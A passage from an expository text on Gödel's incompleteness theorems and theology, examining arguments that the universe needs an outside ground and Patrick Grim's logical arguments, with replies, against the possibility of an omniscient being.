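Some religious writers use incompleteness to argue that something must exist outside the universe. Perry Marshall, in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem: The Universe, Mathematics and God*, takes Gödel to have shown that every logical system relies on something outside it, and concludes that a logical universe has an outside cause. He grants that this is not a formal proof of God's existence, but maintains that atheism "violates the laws of reason and logic". A web page titled *Gödel's Incompleteness* uses the second theorem instead. If the universe is all there is, it argues, nobody can ever verify that the laws of physics are consistent, so whatever grounds reality must lie outside it. Both arguments have roughly this form:

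1. The universe obeys logic and mathematics, so it is a formal system to which Gödel's theorems apply.
2. Such a system cannot prove every truth about itself and cannot prove its own consistency.
3. A system cannot explain or ground what it cannot prove.
4. Therefore something outside the universe explains or grounds it.

**Is the universe an axiom system?** The universe consists of things such as stars and particles, not axioms and rules, though a theory about them may be a formal system. In *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, Romero (2026) sets out general relativity in ten axioms, of which five are mathematical, two are physical, and three connect the symbols with the things they stand for. The Earth's orbit around the Sun does not depend on anyone deriving it from these axioms.

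Romero also warns against mistaking the limits of a theory for features of the world. Under certain conditions, general relativity predicts that paths through spacetime end at a "singularity". Romero argues that a singularity is a gap in the theory's description, not an object. He adds that Gödel's theorem does not prevent physicists from axiomatising individual theories, and that a statement that cannot be proved in one theory can be proved in another.

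Treating the universe as a formal system can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In 2010 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers suggested that the laws of the universe must be consistent and complete, because otherwise the universe would not exist. The logician Peter Smith (2010) began his answer by defining a formal system. The reader used "complete" to mean that no law is missing, but a system is complete in Gödel's sense only if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. The rules of the Game of Life are complete in the reader's sense, yet no consistent formal system can answer every question about how the game's patterns will develop.

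The same ambiguity affects *Gödel's Theorem*, a VoegelinView essay which infers that there can be no theory of everything because relativity and quantum physics are formal systems. Gödel's theorem does rule out a theory of everything that has to prove every truth, including every truth of arithmetic, but not one that only has to state all the fundamental laws.

**Does every system leave something unproved?** Step 2 is correct for a consistent theory of physics with enough arithmetic, but not for every logical system. Marshall illustrates it with Euclid's five postulates, which he calls true but unprovable. But every axiom has a one-line proof in its own system, and elementary Euclidean geometry is one of the complete systems described earlier.

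PA does not prove its Gödel sentence, but there is a good explanation of why the sentence is true: if any number coded a proof of it, PA would be inconsistent. Faizal and colleagues likewise argue that a truth can have a sufficient reason without a formal proof.

Conversely, a proof does not have to explain what it proves. One could add "the universe exists" to a theory as an axiom and prove it in one line, but that would not explain why the universe exists. Marshall compares the universe to a bicycle, which cannot explain itself because its existence depends on a factory. But this dependence does not come from incompleteness, since a bicycle would need a factory even if every formal system were complete.

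The argument from the second theorem goes from a premise about verifying that the laws of physics are consistent to a conclusion about what grounds their existence, which is a different matter. If a theory correctly describes the world, it is consistent, because truths do not contradict each other. Physicists' evidence that a theory is correct comes from observation, and a proof of the theory's consistency within the theory itself would add as little support as it would for Peano arithmetic.

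If the ground of the universe is itself a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, it has its own Gödel sentence and, by step 3, needs a further ground outside it, and so on without end. Religious writers can reply that God is not a formal system, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to him. But the universe is not a formal system either, so the theorems do not apply to it, and the argument gives no reason to look outside it.

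More careful religious writers draw weaker conclusions from the theorem. The VoegelinView essay criticises the demand for proof in all things as a kind of arrogance, without trying to derive God's existence from the theorem. It points out that people already rely on informal judgement when they choose axioms, and quotes Stanley Jaki, a Benedictine priest and historian of science, who concluded that human reasoning ultimately depends on informal and intuitive steps as well as formal ones.

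Jaki also argued that physicists could never show a final theory to be necessarily true. The universe would then remain contingent, meaning it could have been different, and one could still ask why it is as it is. This question is legitimate, but it does not depend on Gödel's theorems. Many consistent theories describe universes with laws unlike ours, so even a proof that our best theory is consistent would not explain why the universe it describes is the one that exists. The errors in Marshall's argument therefore do not weaken theologians' arguments from contingency.

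## An omniscient being modelled as a formal system

In his 1988 paper, Grim supposes that an omniscient being's knowledge has the structure of a formal system, and finds that the being would always miss some truth. Religious writers can say that God is not a formal system. Grim does not take his result to refute omniscience, and goes on to look for arguments that also cover knowledge no program could list.

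### Grim's ideal knower

Grim compares a knower to a formal system. The basic truths it knows correspond to the system's axioms, and the truths that follow from them correspond to its theorems. The comparison concerns only what the knower knows, and Grim allows that how it comes to know things may be nothing like a proof.

No human fits this model, because nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge has the same difficulty, and he replied that it describes a world in which people follow up all the consequences of what they know. Grim can accept this idealisation more easily, since he is interested in a divine knower.

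He gives his ideal knower three limits:

- A program can list its basic truths.
- Its statements have finite length and use symbols that one can list.
- Its rules of inference each use finitely many premises.

The basic truths include axioms for arithmetic, and Grim adds infinitely many propositions of physics and the true propositions of macroeconomics. Everything the knower knows is true, so the corresponding system is consistent. Gödel's first theorem then implies that the system cannot prove some truth of arithmetic, so the knower does not know it. Adding missing truths as axioms still leaves the system incomplete, as long as a program can list the additions.

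Grim remarks that theologians need not see this as a negative result, since it could contribute to the *via negativa*, the tradition of approaching God by saying what God is not. Theologians often call God's knowledge infinite, but this knower also has infinite knowledge and is not omniscient. The result shows only that an omniscient God would not be a knower of this kind. Some philosophers hold that the same three limits apply to human thought. Grim adds that if they are right, theologians could welcome the result as a precise version of the doctrine that humans cannot comprehend God's mind.

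### Proofs with infinitely many premises

Grim next considers systems that go beyond these limits. One way to do this is to allow the omega-rule, which has infinitely many premises. If 0 has a property, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on, the rule lets us infer that every number has it.

With this rule, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove its old Gödel sentence G. For each number n, PA already proves that n does not code a proof of G. The omega-rule lets PA infer from these results that no number codes a proof of G, which is equivalent to G.

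The omega-rule makes arithmetic complete. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") at the front. PA can prove every true sentence that has no quantifiers. A true sentence that begins with "there is" follows from one of its true instances, and one that begins with "for all" follows from all its instances by the omega-rule. Every true sentence therefore has a proof built up from simpler truths.

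*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) credits Kurt Schütte with a stronger result from 1956, that for every arithmetical truth, a program can generate such an infinite proof. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because although the program can write out any part of the proof, no general method can check that an infinite structure of this kind is a proof.

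An omniscient being would also have to know about things other than numbers, where the omega-rule achieves less. Rosser (1937), in *Gödel Theorems for Non-Constructive Logics*, added the rule to the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which also deals with sets of numbers. He showed, assuming a suitable form of consistency, that some sentences remain undecidable even with unlimited use of the rule. The argument for arithmetic does not carry over, because the omega-rule has one premise for each number, and by Cantor's theorem there are more sets of numbers than numbers. Grim reports the same limit for systems that use transfinite induction, which can be complete for arithmetic but not for infinite sets.

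### Adding consistency statements without end

Turing proposed another approach in 1939. Someone who accepts PA has reason to accept that it is consistent, and so to add Con(PA) as an axiom. The new system does not prove its own consistency either, so one adds a sentence expressing that it is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one collects all the axioms into one system and continues.

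Turing's completeness theorem covers truths of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P. For each such truth, some progression of this kind proves it one step after the first infinite series of steps. In 1962 Solomon Feferman reached every arithmetical truth by adding stronger axioms. For each formula, an axiom states that if the previous system proves the formula for a particular number, the formula is true of that number.

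These results depend on how one describes the axioms. Turing's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved. A simplified version of his method uses a program that lists the axioms of PA while searching for a counterexample to the theorem. If the program finds one, it adds the axiom 0 = 1.

Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. Without assuming the theorem, PA can prove that if it were false, the listed system would be inconsistent. If we add the axiom "the system this program lists is consistent", Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately. The new axiom appears to state that PA is consistent, but we can recognise that it does only if we already know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

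In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) quotes Turing's remark that the completeness theorem is "of no value", because anyone who uses it to prove Fermat's theorem has really assumed that Fermat's theorem is true. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Feferman's proof uses increasingly intricate descriptions of the same sort.

Different truths need different descriptions, because no single progression of the kind Turing used can prove all truths of the form he considered. If one could, a program could list all those truths, which is impossible. Feferman showed that there is an endless path through the possible descriptions along which every arithmetical truth becomes provable. But Walsh points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

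Grim objects that these progressions succeed only through "basic ignorance". A system may prove that whatever a certain description picks out is consistent, without being able to prove that the description picks out the system itself. An omniscient being would recognise the right descriptions, but only because it already knew the truths that the progression was meant to supply.

The last systems Grim considers are R. G. Jeroslow's "experimental logics", which can withdraw axioms and so resemble someone learning by trial and error. Jeroslow proved that if such a logic is consistent, eventually settles on what it accepts, and draws the consequences, it cannot obtain all truths of the form Turing considered.

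Grim concludes that none of these systems is an acceptable model of omniscience, but that this does not rule one out. He thinks the most promising candidates are systems whose axioms no program can list.

### More properties than predicates

Grim also gives two arguments that put no such limits on axioms or proofs. One concerns what a system can express. A predicate is a formula with one free variable, and the objects of a system are the things it is about. Grim calls a system self-reflective if each of its predicates is one of its objects. PA is self-reflective because each of its predicates has a Gödel number.

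A self-reflective system has at least as many objects as predicates. If we treat a property as the set of things that have it, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more properties of the objects than there are objects. Some property therefore has no predicate, and the system cannot express that a particular object has it. Grim calls this expressive incompleteness. For PA, Tarski's theorem shows that being the Gödel number of a true sentence is one such property.

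This argument does not involve proofs, so it applies to any language in which one can discuss all of its predicates. Grim also gives a version for minds, with conceptions of properties in place of predicates. An omniscient mind would know things about its own conceptions, so it would have at least as many objects of knowledge as conceptions. But those objects would have more properties than there are objects, so the mind would lack conceptions of some of those properties.

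If a mind knows about three pebbles and has a separate conception of each set of them, it has eight conceptions. If it also knows about these conceptions, it has 11 objects of knowledge, which form 2,048 sets. Each time it adds the conceptions it lacks, it has more objects of knowledge and needs still more conceptions. Cantor's theorem implies that the mind can't have a separate conception of every set of these objects, even if it has infinitely many conceptions.

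Grim credits J. H. Sobel with a related argument about self-knowledge that applies even to beings that are not omniscient. Suppose that, for every set of propositions a being knows, the being also knows that the set contains only propositions it knows. Each set then gives the being a different proposition to know. By Cantor's theorem, there are more of these sets than propositions the being knows, so the being would know more propositions than it knows. Grim writes that "even 'Know thyself' has Cantorian limits". Sobel's argument assumes that the propositions the being knows form a set.

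### A truth that the system can express but not prove

Grim's other argument is closer to Gödel's. Its conclusion, which he calls internal incompleteness, is that a system does not prove some truth that it can express. He makes four assumptions:

- The system is self-reflective.
- It proves only truths.
- It can express that a sentence is a theorem of the system.
- It can express some way of matching objects with predicates so that every predicate has an object.

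Let N be the predicate that applies to an object if the system does not prove that the object's matching predicate applies to it. Since N is a predicate, some object n matches it. N(n) then means that the system does not prove N(n). If N(n) were false, the system would prove it, and so would prove a falsehood. N(n) is therefore true, and the system does not prove it.

Unlike Gödel's theorem, this argument does not require that a program can list the system's axioms or that proofs are finite. A "theorem" could be any sentence in some collection of truths, however someone came to know it.

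To apply the argument to a mind, Grim needs the mind to have a conception of what it knows and of how its conceptions match the properties they are about. Let N now be the property a conception has if the mind does not know that the conception has the property it is about. The conception of a horse has N, because it is not a horse and so the mind does not know that it is one. The conception of a conception lacks N, because it is a conception and an omniscient mind would know this.

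If the mind's conception of N lacked N, the mind would know that the conception had N. But nobody can know a falsehood, so the conception has N, and the mind does not know this.

Grim finds the expressive argument more persuasive because it is simpler and requires less similarity between knowers and systems. He writes of the internal argument that "conviction may fade as the analogy begins to show the strain". A defender of omniscience could answer both arguments by denying that what an omniscient being knows is like any system.

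Grim thinks one could answer this reply by strengthening the analogy step by step, or by stating the arguments entirely in terms of knowers, but he prefers to avoid the issue with a shorter argument about the set of all truths. He returns to Gödel's theorems in *The Incomplete Universe* (1991), but in *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000) he leaves out the arguments based on them and defends four others.

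### Knowledge that no program can list

Of the sentences in PA's language, an omniscient being by definition knows exactly the true ones. The set of these truths is consistent and complete, but no program can list it. Such a being is therefore not one of Grim's ideal knowers, and Gödel's theorem does not imply that it misses anything.

Step 2 of the popular argument against omniscience is therefore unjustified. It requires an all-knowing being to be or contain a formal system that fully describes that being, but the being's knowledge could include everything Peano arithmetic proves without being limited to what any formal system proves.

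A program might still be able to list what the being knows if the being worked out its knowledge step by step from a limited stock of basic truths. Aquinas denied that God knows things this way. In the article *Whether the knowledge of God is discursive*, he considers the objection that God must reason from one thing to another because he knows things through himself, as one knows an effect through its cause.

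According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas held that God sees everything together and does not derive one truth from another, but still knows which conclusions follow from which premises. Aquinas distinguishes between reasoning from premises to a conclusion and judging an argument when one sees its premises and conclusion together.

This does not refute Grim's model, which concerns only what the being knows. A being could know every theorem of PA, and no other arithmetical truths, without deducing any of them. A program could then still list what the being knew about arithmetic. But Aquinas's view removes one reason to think that a program could list everything God knows.

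The philosopher George Mavrodes took the opposite view to Aquinas and conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. Even if it is, a program may not be able to list that knowledge, because God might use the omega-rule or begin from truths that no program can list.

The example of arithmetical truth is less help against Grim's internal argument. If PA proves only truths, the cases compare as follows.

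| Body of truths | Can a program list it? | Does it include every truth expressible in its language? | Can its language express which sentences belong to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems of PA | yes | no | yes |
| All arithmetical truths | no | yes | no |
| What an omniscient being knows, if it has a language for all of it | no | yes | yes |

The internal argument fails for the set of arithmetical truths only because PA's language cannot define that set, as Tarski's theorem shows. An omniscient being, however, knows which propositions it knows. If it can state this and describe its own predicates in a single language, it meets the argument's conditions.

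A defender of omniscience can deny that the being's knowledge has this structure. In the models of knowledge that economists use, Ann can know everything, including all facts about her own knowledge, because no event in these models holds in exactly the states where she does not know it. This defence fails if N(n), or its counterpart for a mind, expresses a true proposition. The internal argument then depends on whether a sentence can truly state that the being does not know that very sentence, and no longer on an analogy with formal systems.

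### Which premise a theist must deny

Grim's expressive argument does not depend on whether a program can list the being's knowledge. Applied to an omniscient being, it needs four premises:

1. The being knows something about each of its own conceptions of properties.
2. The things that it knows about form a set.
3. For every set of those things, there is a property that all and only its members have.
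4. The being needs a separate conception of each property to know which things have it.

By premises 3 and 4, the being needs at least as many conceptions as there are sets of things it knows about. By premise 1, it has no more conceptions than there are things it knows about. Given premise 2, these two claims contradict Cantor's theorem, so a theist has to deny at least one premise.

Premise 1 is hard to deny if the being has such conceptions, since an omniscient being knows the truths about itself. Denying premise 3 does not help much. A theist could say that the members of an arbitrary set, such as a pebble, the number 7 and the Moon, have no genuine property in common, but the Moon would still belong to the set, and the being would have to know that.

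A theist also cannot accept that some properties are beyond the being's grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Arthur Prior's view that God's omniscience means that whenever a thing has a property, God knows that it does. Grim similarly insists in *Problems with Omniscience* that omniscience requires more than knowing everything a being of some particular type could know.

Premise 4 is more open to doubt. The philosopher William Alston argued that God has no beliefs, and that his knowledge is an immediate, undivided awareness of all truth. If so, there may be no separate conceptions to count. Other philosophers have criticised Alston's view. Even if Alston is right, Grim could ask whether the truths God knows form a set, instead of counting God's conceptions.

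A theist has a better reason to deny premise 2. An omniscient being knows about every set, and in standard set theory there is no set of all sets. The things the being knows about therefore do not form a set, and Cantor's theorem, which is about sets, does not apply to them directly. But there is at least one truth about each thing, such as that it is identical to itself, so a theist who gives this answer must also accept that the truths an omniscient being knows are too many to form a set.

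## An omniscient being and the sentence it cannot know

A theist who accepts that there are too many truths to form a set still has to answer arguments that don't depend on how many truths there are. Each of these arguments needs only one sentence about whether God believes or knows something.

### The Divine Liar

Grim (1983), in *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, starts from the sentence "God believes that this sentence is false", which he calls the Divine Liar. If it is true, God believes that a true sentence is false. If it is false, God does not believe that it is false, so he fails to believe a truth. Calling the sentence neither true nor false does not solve the problem, because God would then know that it was neither and would not believe that it was false, which would make the sentence false.

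Grim later used a strengthened version. Let D be this sentence:

D: God does not believe that D is true.

If D is true, God does not believe it, so he misses a truth. If D is false, God believes it, so he believes a falsehood. Either way, God does not believe all and only truths.

One can write such a sentence about anybody. "Ann does not believe that this sentence is true" creates a problem only if Ann is omniscient. Otherwise, she can fail to believe it while everyone else correctly believes it.

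An omniscient being could avoid the question "Is your answer 'no'?" by declining to answer. It cannot avoid D this way, because D is about belief and is true if God has no belief about it.

The philosopher John Abbruzzese dismissed the original Divine Liar as "a garble of words", a phrase he took from Richard Swinburne. Grim replied that this does not dispose of the strengthened version:

1. If D is meaningless, D is not true.
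2. God believes only truths.
3. So God does not believe that D is true.

Line 3 is D, word for word. Anyone who calls D meaningless and accepts line 2 therefore seems committed to asserting D.

### The paradox of the Knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox of the Knower in 1960. They derived it from a puzzle about a teacher who announces that an examination will fall on a day the pupils will not know in advance. The diagonal lemma supplies the paradox's self-reference, so it does not use the phrase "this sentence". In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim (1988) uses the paradox to argue against omniscience.

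Take Robinson arithmetic and add a predicate K, so that K⌜p⌝ means that an omniscient God knows the sentence p. Three principles then seem obvious:

- Factivity: K⌜p⌝ → p. If God knows p, then p.
- Knowledge of factivity: K⌜K⌜p⌝ → p⌝. God knows every sentence of the form "if God knows p, then p".
- Closure under proof: if arithmetic allows us to prove q from p, then K⌜p⌝ → K⌜q⌝.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence A that is equivalent to "God knows that not-A". A contradiction follows in eight steps.

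1. A ↔ K⌜¬A⌝, by the choice of A.
2. K⌜¬A⌝ → ¬A, by factivity.
3. A → ¬A, by lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬A, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. Arithmetic allows us to prove ¬A from line 2, as lines 1 to 4 show.
6. God knows line 2, by knowledge of factivity.
7. K⌜¬A⌝, by closure and lines 5 and 6.
8. A, by lines 1 and 7. This contradicts line 4.

The proof uses only one instance of each principle, so a defender cannot escape by finding exceptions elsewhere.

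The result is unsurprising if K stands for what a particular person knows, because closure fails for people. Grim points out that the proof also rules out an ideal knower that satisfies all three principles. He concludes that no predicate in a consistent theory containing arithmetic can mean "known by an omniscient God". Since arithmetic is necessarily true, he infers that an omniscient being is impossible.

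That inference needs a further premise. The proof is about a predicate, so it counts against the being only if we could add a predicate for the being's knowledge to arithmetic and all three principles would then be true.

### Treating knowledge as an operator

A theist might say that "God knows that" is an operator, as in the consistent logic S5, so that the diagonal lemma does not apply to it.

Grim replies that such a language is safe only because of what it cannot express. To state that God is omniscient, it has to generalise: for every p, if p, then God knows that p. Suppose it can also express that a number n is the code of a sentence p. It can then define a predicate:

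K*(n): for some p, n is the code of p and God knows that p.

The three principles seem as obvious for K* as for K, and the contradiction returns. Grim thinks it would be far too drastic to avoid this by forbidding a language to name its own sentences, since anyone can name a sentence by putting quotation marks around it.

In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim then constructs the paradox for an operator. He adds variables for propositions to Robinson arithmetic and codes each formula as another sentence instead of a number. An operator that applies to these codes obeys a version of the diagonal lemma, and similar principles for the operator lead to a contradiction.

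An operator that applies to a sentence rather than its code can satisfy the three principles without contradiction, even in Grim's enlarged system. Other logicians had shown that a knowledge predicate can also be consistent if one restricts what it applies to. Grim concludes, much as Perlis did, that the paradox depends on how much a language can express, not on whether "knows" is a predicate or an operator. Treating "knows" as an operator is therefore not enough to defend omniscience, because an omniscient being would also know truths that only richer languages can express.

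### Denying that the sentence expresses a proposition

Omniscience is knowledge of propositions, so if D expresses no proposition, it gives God nothing to know. The argument that D would be true because God does not believe it also fails, because D then states nothing, including that God does not believe it.

In 1983 Grim considered this the most plausible reply, but he thought it had problems. The theist has to accept that God does not believe that D is true, and the natural way to state this is to repeat D's exact words. The theist must then hold that one of two identically worded sentences expresses a truth and the other expresses nothing. The theist also has to explain why D expresses nothing when "This sentence has five words", which also refers to itself, is plainly true.

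By 1988 Grim thought the reply failed. He redefined K* so that K*(n) means "sentence number n expresses a proposition that God knows". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence U equivalent to K*⌜¬U⌝.

Suppose ¬U expresses no proposition. Then it does not express a proposition that God knows, so K*⌜¬U⌝ is false, and so is U. But this reasoning proves ¬U, and it is hard to see how we could prove a sentence that expresses nothing. A theist can still reply that there are several relations of expressing, each of which covers only sentences that do not mention it, though this reply depends on dividing language into levels.

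### Levels of truth and knowledge

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by replacing the single word "true" with a series of predicates, each of which applies only to sentences containing lower ones. One can treat knowledge the same way. K₀ would cover God's knowledge of sentences that do not mention his knowledge, K₁ his knowledge of sentences that mention only K₀, and so on.

Now let A be equivalent to K₀⌜¬A⌝. Since ¬A mentions K₀, K₀ does not cover it, so K₀⌜¬A⌝ is false and therefore A is false. God knows ¬A, but only in the sense of K₁. K₁⌜¬A⌝ does not imply A, so there is no contradiction.

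Grim objects that the ordinary words "true" and "know" do not seem to have levels. He also argues that levels rule out omniscience, because the sentence "God knows all truths" would have to cover every level and so cannot belong to any. Adding "at some level" brings the paradox back. Consider "God does not know this sentence at any level". If God knew it at some level, it would be true, and so God would not know it at any level. God therefore does not know it at any level, so the sentence is a truth that God does not know.

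Grim finds the same difficulty in two more flexible theories. Saul Kripke uses a single word "true" and extends it in stages, first to sentences such as "Snow is white", then to sentences that call those sentences true, and so on. The liar sentence never receives a truth value, so it is not true, but saying so requires a further language with its own word for truth. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", which Grim calls a serious understatement.

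Tyler Burge compares "true" to words such as "now", which apply to different things in different contexts. He treats general claims about truth as templates with a blank for the level. Grim answers with the template "This template is not true at level i". Anyone who asserts it is committed to its not being true at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and anyone who calls it true is committed to its being true at levels 2, 3, 4 and so on.

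A theist might reply that levels limit what one sentence can state, not what God knows, since he could know every truth at each level. But a strict theory of levels forbids generalising over all levels, as "at each level" does. The theist would then have to hold that God is omniscient in a way that no single sentence can state.

### Restricting what the being knows

According to Jerzak's *Non-Classical Knowledge* (2017), the usual response to the Knower is to give up factivity, knowledge of factivity or closure. The second principle fails for the machine that knows its own code but not that everything it knows is true. For an omniscient being, we cannot give up either of the last two principles and keep factivity, because both follow from factivity and the definition of omniscience. If factivity is true, an omniscient being knows that it is. If we can prove q from something the being knows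 and from true axioms, q is true, so the being knows q as well.

The theist could weaken the definition instead. William Hasker and others have held that God knows only the truths he is able to know. Some open theists hold that certain propositions about the future are neither true nor false, and so reject the law that every proposition or its negation holds. Lampert and Waldrop show in *Grim Variations* that similar paradoxes arise for both views. They assume that God believes no falsehoods and believes everything logic can prove. Let β be a sentence equivalent to "if God believes β, then 0 = 1".

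1. If God believes β, then β, because he believes no falsehoods.
2. If God believes β, then if God believes β, 0 = 1, by line 1 and the choice of β.
3. If God believes β, then 0 = 1, because line 2 states the same condition twice.
4. β, by line 3 and the choice of β.
5. God believes β, because lines 1 to 4 prove it.
6. 0 = 1, by lines 3 and 5.

This argument does not depend on God knowing every truth or on every proposition being true or false. Lampert and Waldrop conclude that the paradoxes arise from the idea of a perfect logical reasoner, which is part of both full omniscience and the weaker views.

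β is the kind of sentence that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, and the argument has a similar assumption. Line 5 depends on a proof that starts from line 1, so God has to accept line 1 himself. A being that was always right but did not know it could escape the argument. A God of limited knowledge might be such a being, though few theists would welcome the idea, but an omniscient God could not be.

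Removing knowledge of factivity from the principles may not be enough either. Grim describes a version of the Knower, due to Robert Barnes, in which the being has to know only one trivial logical truth. In this version, factivity is an axiom of the theory, so closure makes the being know whatever follows from it.

### Accepting the contradiction

Dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true. Milne (2007), in *Omniscient beings are dialetheists*, argues that any omniscient being would have to agree. His argument uses the sentence S, "No omniscient being knows what S expresses".

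1. Suppose that some omniscient being knows what S expresses. Then S is true, so no omniscient being knows it. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Therefore no omniscient being knows what S expresses, which is what S states. So S is true.
3. If there is an omniscient being, it knows every truth, including this one.
4. So if there is an omniscient being, it both knows and does not know what S expresses. It also knows that this contradiction is true.

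Most philosophers take this contradiction as a reason to deny that an omniscient being exists. A dialetheist can accept the contradiction and still hold that the being exists, but would have to add that it is also not omniscient, since there is a truth it does not know. According to *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox* (Santos, 2017), dialetheists similarly conclude from the Knower paradox that human knowledge is inconsistent.

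Grim thinks changing logic would damage theology more than giving up omniscience would. If some propositions are both true and false, a proof that a theological claim is true no longer rules out that it is also false. The argument from β does not use the law that every proposition is either true or false, so denying that law does not block it. A logic that avoids the argument has to reject one of its steps, such as the one from line 2 to line 3.

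Jerzak nevertheless blames classical logic for the Knower paradox. He builds on Hartry Field's theory of truth to develop a consistent theory that keeps factivity, knowledge of factivity and a weak form of closure. This weakens Grim's claim that the three principles cannot hold together, but only for people willing to reason in a weaker logic.

### Is omniscience to blame?

The Knower does not depend on any special feature of knowledge. Grim notes that we can read K as "is true". The principles are then that whatever is true is so, that this principle is itself true, and that whatever follows from a truth is true, and the same eight lines lead to a contradiction. This is close to Tarski's theorem, but the Knower assumes less because it does not need the principle that if p, then p is true.

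Grim had found the same problem in a common definition of the actual world as a consistent set of all true propositions. The problem arises with the sentence "This sentence does not express a member of that set". If it does express a member, it is false, so the set contains a falsehood. If it does not, it is true, so the set leaves out a truth.

Grim concludes that there is no coherent notion of all truth, and therefore none of omniscience. A theist can argue instead that omniscience is coherent because truth is. People still call sentences true despite the liar paradox, so everyone needs a theory of truth that avoids it. If God knows all and only the truths, "true" and "known by God" apply to the same sentences. Replacing "true" with "known by God" throughout any consistent theory of truth therefore gives a consistent theory of God's knowledge.

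Such a theory might hold that line 2 of the Knower is not true when A is the problematic sentence. God can then be omniscient without knowing line 2, and the proof stops at line 6. The theory still has to explain why line 2 is not true, given that it seems to follow from what "know" means.

Grim's side can reply that if the best theory of truth divides truth into levels, the theory may be consistent and still leave no way to state that God knows all truths. But such a theory also leaves no way to state that every sentence is either true or not true, and many philosophers would take that as a reason to look for a better theory.

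The second answer is that sentences such as D and Milne's S are paradoxical only if there is an omniscient being. If there is none, Milne's sentence is true. The liar sentence is paradoxical whatever beings exist, so denying that an omniscient being exists solves the problem of D but not the liar paradox. The theist can reply that everyone has to deal with the liar anyway, and a solution to it may also deal with D. Whether it does depends on which theory of truth is correct, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

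### Could a being know that nothing is unknown to it?

An omniscient being would know that it was omniscient, because that would be one of the truths. In *Is Omniscience Possible?* (1963), the philosopher Roland Puccetti argued that no being could know this, because it would have to know that no facts were unknown to it, and it could not establish that by going through the facts it knew. Fred Newman replied a year later in *Omniscience Is Possible*. Lembke calls this a good reply in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem* (2012).

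One answer to Puccetti is that people know some general negative claims, such as that there is no largest prime number, without checking every case. A being can also know that it knows everything without contradiction. In the two-state weather model, Ann with a window knows every event that holds. Because this is true in both states, she also knows that she knows every such event. An argument like Puccetti's therefore needs an assumption about how a being could acquire such knowledge.

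The philosopher Robert Bass gives a more detailed argument of this kind. He imagines a supposedly omniscient person called Todd and "hiders", beings that can conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else.

1. If a hider is hiding from Todd, he misses a fact. So if Todd is omniscient, there are no hiders in hiding, and he knows this.
2. Todd cannot tell a world without hiders from one in which hiders are hiding. So he can know that there are none only if he knows that they are impossible.
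3. The idea of a hider contains no apparent contradiction, so Todd cannot rule hiders out on that ground.
4. The existence of an omniscient being would make hiders impossible, but Todd cannot appeal to this without first knowing that there is such a being.

Bass admits that hiders might be impossible for a reason that logic does not reveal. But he thinks that even if Todd had a proof that an omniscient being existed, Todd would still have to find out that he was that being. Other divine attributes would not help him. Never having failed at anything, for example, would not prove that he was all-powerful, since he might have had secret help or never tried anything too hard for him.

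The argument assumes that Todd needs independent grounds for believing that he is omniscient. A theist who agrees with William Alston that God is immediately aware of all truth can deny this. Bass replies that people's immediate knowledge can be mistaken, and that if hiders are impossible, there must be an explicit proof that they are. But God's awareness need not be fallible in the way human perception is, and it is not obvious that every impossibility has a proof. Bass's argument is therefore strongest against a being that learns about the world from evidence, as people do.

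Dennis Whitcomb has argued that knowledge of one's own omniscience would be circular. God would know that he was omniscient partly because he was omniscient, and he would be omniscient partly because he knew every truth, including the truth that he was omniscient. His knowledge of his omniscience would then help to explain itself, which Whitcomb assumes is impossible.

One could respond that God need only know what is knowable, and that his omniscience is not knowable. Lecture notes from Harvard University (2023) give Whitcomb's objections. Under this definition, every being would count as omniscient if nobody could know anything. A theist would also have to say "God knows every knowable fact, but I do not know that he does", which is absurd to assert. It would be even stranger if people could know that God was omniscient but God could not.

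In *Is omniscience impossible?*, Peels (2012) replies that Whitcomb's argument has several unacceptable consequences. Similar reasoning seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge. Suppose Ann knows that somebody knows something. She knows this partly because it is true, and it is true partly because of each case in which somebody knows something, including Ann's own. By Whitcomb's standard, Ann could not know that somebody knows something.

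## An omniscient being and the set of all truths

In a 1988 paper, Grim argues that no set contains every truth and concludes that no being knows every truth. This is his shortest argument against omniscience, and it uses neither formal systems nor sentences about God's beliefs.

### Why no set contains every truth

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a set T of all truths.
2. Choose any truth t. For each subset of T, either it is true that t belongs to that subset or it is true that t does not.
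3. Each subset therefore gives a different truth, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
5. So there are more truths than members of T, and T leaves some out.

Suppose a set contains only two truths, that snow is white and that grass is green. It has four subsets, counting the empty set. "Snow is white" belongs to two of them and not to the other two, which gives four new truths. The six truths together form 64 sets, each of which gives a truth, and so on. By Cantor's theorem, even an infinite set of truths has more subsets than members, so it also leaves some truths out.

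The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord suggested giving up the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets. In reply, Grim's *On Omniscience and a 'Set of All Truths'* gives a version of the argument that does not use this axiom. Let T be the supposed set of all truths, and let C contain the members of T that are about sets of truths. Suppose a rule assigns a different member of C to each member of T. Now form the set of every truth that does not belong to the set its assigned truth is about. C contains a truth about this new set, but by Cantor's reasoning the rule cannot assign that truth to any member of T. So C would be larger than T, which is impossible because C is part of T.

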